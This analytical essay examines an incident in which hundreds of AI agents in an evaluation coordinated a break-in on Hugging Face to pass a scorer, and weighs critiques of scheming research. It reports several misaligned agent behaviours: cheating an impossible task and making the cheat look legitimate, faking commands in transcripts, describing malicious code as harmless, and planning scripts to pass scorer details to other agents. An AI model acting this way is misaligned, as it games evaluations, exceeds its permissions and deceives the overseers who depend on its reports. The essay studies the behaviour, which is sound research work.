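Understanding the scorer was probably a subgoal that served the goal of passing. One agent planned to leave behind a script that would send the others information about the scorer after its own run had ended. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the script had more than a 10 per cent chance of making it fail, decided that the information wasn't worth the risk, and deleted the script. If learning about the scorer had been its final goal, the agent would have had little reason to delete the script.

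The agents' behaviour suggests that they were trying to get a passing score rather than to solve the evaluation tasks. When a task is solvable, an agent with either goal may behave in the same way. An impossible task distinguishes the two goals, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. An agent that wanted to solve the task as set would have had little left to do except report that it couldn't be done. Instead, hundreds of agents worked on ways to make a cheat look legitimate. OpenAI's report describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is closer to the evidence when it calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

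The goal of passing their own test does not explain everything the agents did. Some took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances, to learn something for the other agents. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early for such an experiment. It agreed after other agents pressed it and it reasoned that its own chances might already be close to zero. Its choice is compatible with wanting as many agents as possible to pass, and also with doing what a coordinator told it to do. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

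### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of this explanation depends on the models' chains of thought, the text they wrote before acting. The investigators had the raw text for about 1,300 transcripts. This text was evidence separate from the break-in itself, so the explanation is not circular. It also showed what the agents took to be true about the scorer, as well as what they seemed to want.

The agents' reasoning was in one respect more reliable than the record of their actions. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such fakes, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. In at least one case the reasoning revealed the fake, because the agent remarked that the trick had worked. A search for agents planning to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer found no evidence of it, and the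 agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning.

That is a reason to think that the agents weren't writing for the scorer, but it doesn't show that the text gives the real causes of their actions. Summerfield's group, discussed below, cites experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question. The hint often changed the answer, but the models' reasoning mentioned relying on it in only 20 to 30 per cent of those cases. An agent may therefore act on a motive that it never writes down. METR found that agents rarely wrote about avoiding detection by people, but cautions that its searches could have missed stronger examples.

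Reasoning is better evidence of a motive when it leads to a choice that another motive would make unlikely. The agent that deleted its script compared risks in writing and then acted on that comparison, somewhat to the detriment of the other agents. By contrast, a leading coordinator of the attack wrote that Hugging Face might hold logs of earlier attempts at its task, that even failed attempts could contain new ideas, and that it had enough budget to help others. Almost any next step would fit that reasoning. According to METR, agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them and joined in the hope of finding something interesting. For those agents there may be no fact about which motive was the main one, as Dennett thought could happen with people.

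The investigators also had to rely on other AI systems for most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out. Even readers who completely trust the agents' written reasoning must decide how far to trust an AI's selection from it.

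### Lessons from ape language

A year before the break-in, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised the way researchers interpret such behaviour. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), is about "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want it to have. They argue that the evidence for scheming resembles the evidence from the 1960s and 1970s that apes could learn language, though they do not claim that scheming is impossible.

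In the best-known example, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird". She might have been coining a phrase, or she might have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both. Her trainers, who had raised her almost as their own child, recorded impressive moments without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, at first an enthusiast, recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, systematically and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs asking repeatedly for an orange. Earlier researchers had not ruled out the simpler hypothesis that the apes produced signs more or less at random until they got what they wanted.

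Summerfield and colleagues find the same faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretation. People often repeat that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him about being blind, but leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In other studies, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, one of which is to shut itself down, and treat its wavering as resistance to being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with desserts. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another was better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

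The Hugging Face investigation avoids some of these faults. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into breaking in. The investigators considered several motives, and they counted behaviour across a nearly complete set of transcripts as well as quoting striking passages. But their figures on motives come from an AI classifier whose work they had little time to check, and there was no control group. One mundane hypothesis is that agents joined because others were already doing it. When the attack started, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for some hours. More than 90 per cent of them quickly took part, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

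Terrace's remedy would work here too. People who did not know METR's conclusion could classify a random sample of the transcripts, and researchers could compare their answers with the AI's. To test the hypothesis about imitation, researchers could show new agents messages in which most participants refused to attack anyone. If the new agents also refused, wanting to understand the scorer would not be enough to explain why the original agents joined the attack.

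### Prediction without a verdict on minds

Summerfield's group also objects to describing models as if they had beliefs and intentions. Like Shanahan and colleagues, they compare a model to an actor, and they add that an actor's performance as a gangster doesn't predict how he will behave off stage. One could reply, in the spirit of Dennett, that saying the agents wanted to understand the scorer may be justified because it helps predict what they do, whether or not they have minds. Summerfield and colleagues leave room for this reply by granting that terms for human mental states may be part of a reasonable description of a model's behaviour, but they ask researchers to be careful about what the terms imply.

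Which goal we attribute to the agents has practical consequences. Suppose OpenAI publishes exactly how the scorer works before another round of tests. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer, they would have less reason to break in anywhere. If they wanted worked solutions, publishing the rules would make little difference, and removing solutions from public datasets would matter more. Someone who refuses to say that a model wants anything could still make these predictions and test which is right.

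This reply answers the objection about language but not the one about evidence. The comparison with an actor is partly a warning that behaviour in one setting may not predict behaviour in another. That criticism would apply to a goal attributed only to fit the events of one week in July. The investigation did not cover whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

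According to OpenAI's report, an agent in a training run in May needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, and left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, another agent that needed the same file searched for it on Hugging Face. Both actions are what we would expect if agents tend to keep looking for a way round whatever blocks a task, and that tendency also fits the break-in. An interest in the scorer would not have led anyone to expect either action. So far, though, the evidence for this broader description is a handful of episodes that came to light because something had gone wrong. To find out how strong the tendency is, researchers would also need to count the blocked tasks on which agents stopped and reported the problem.
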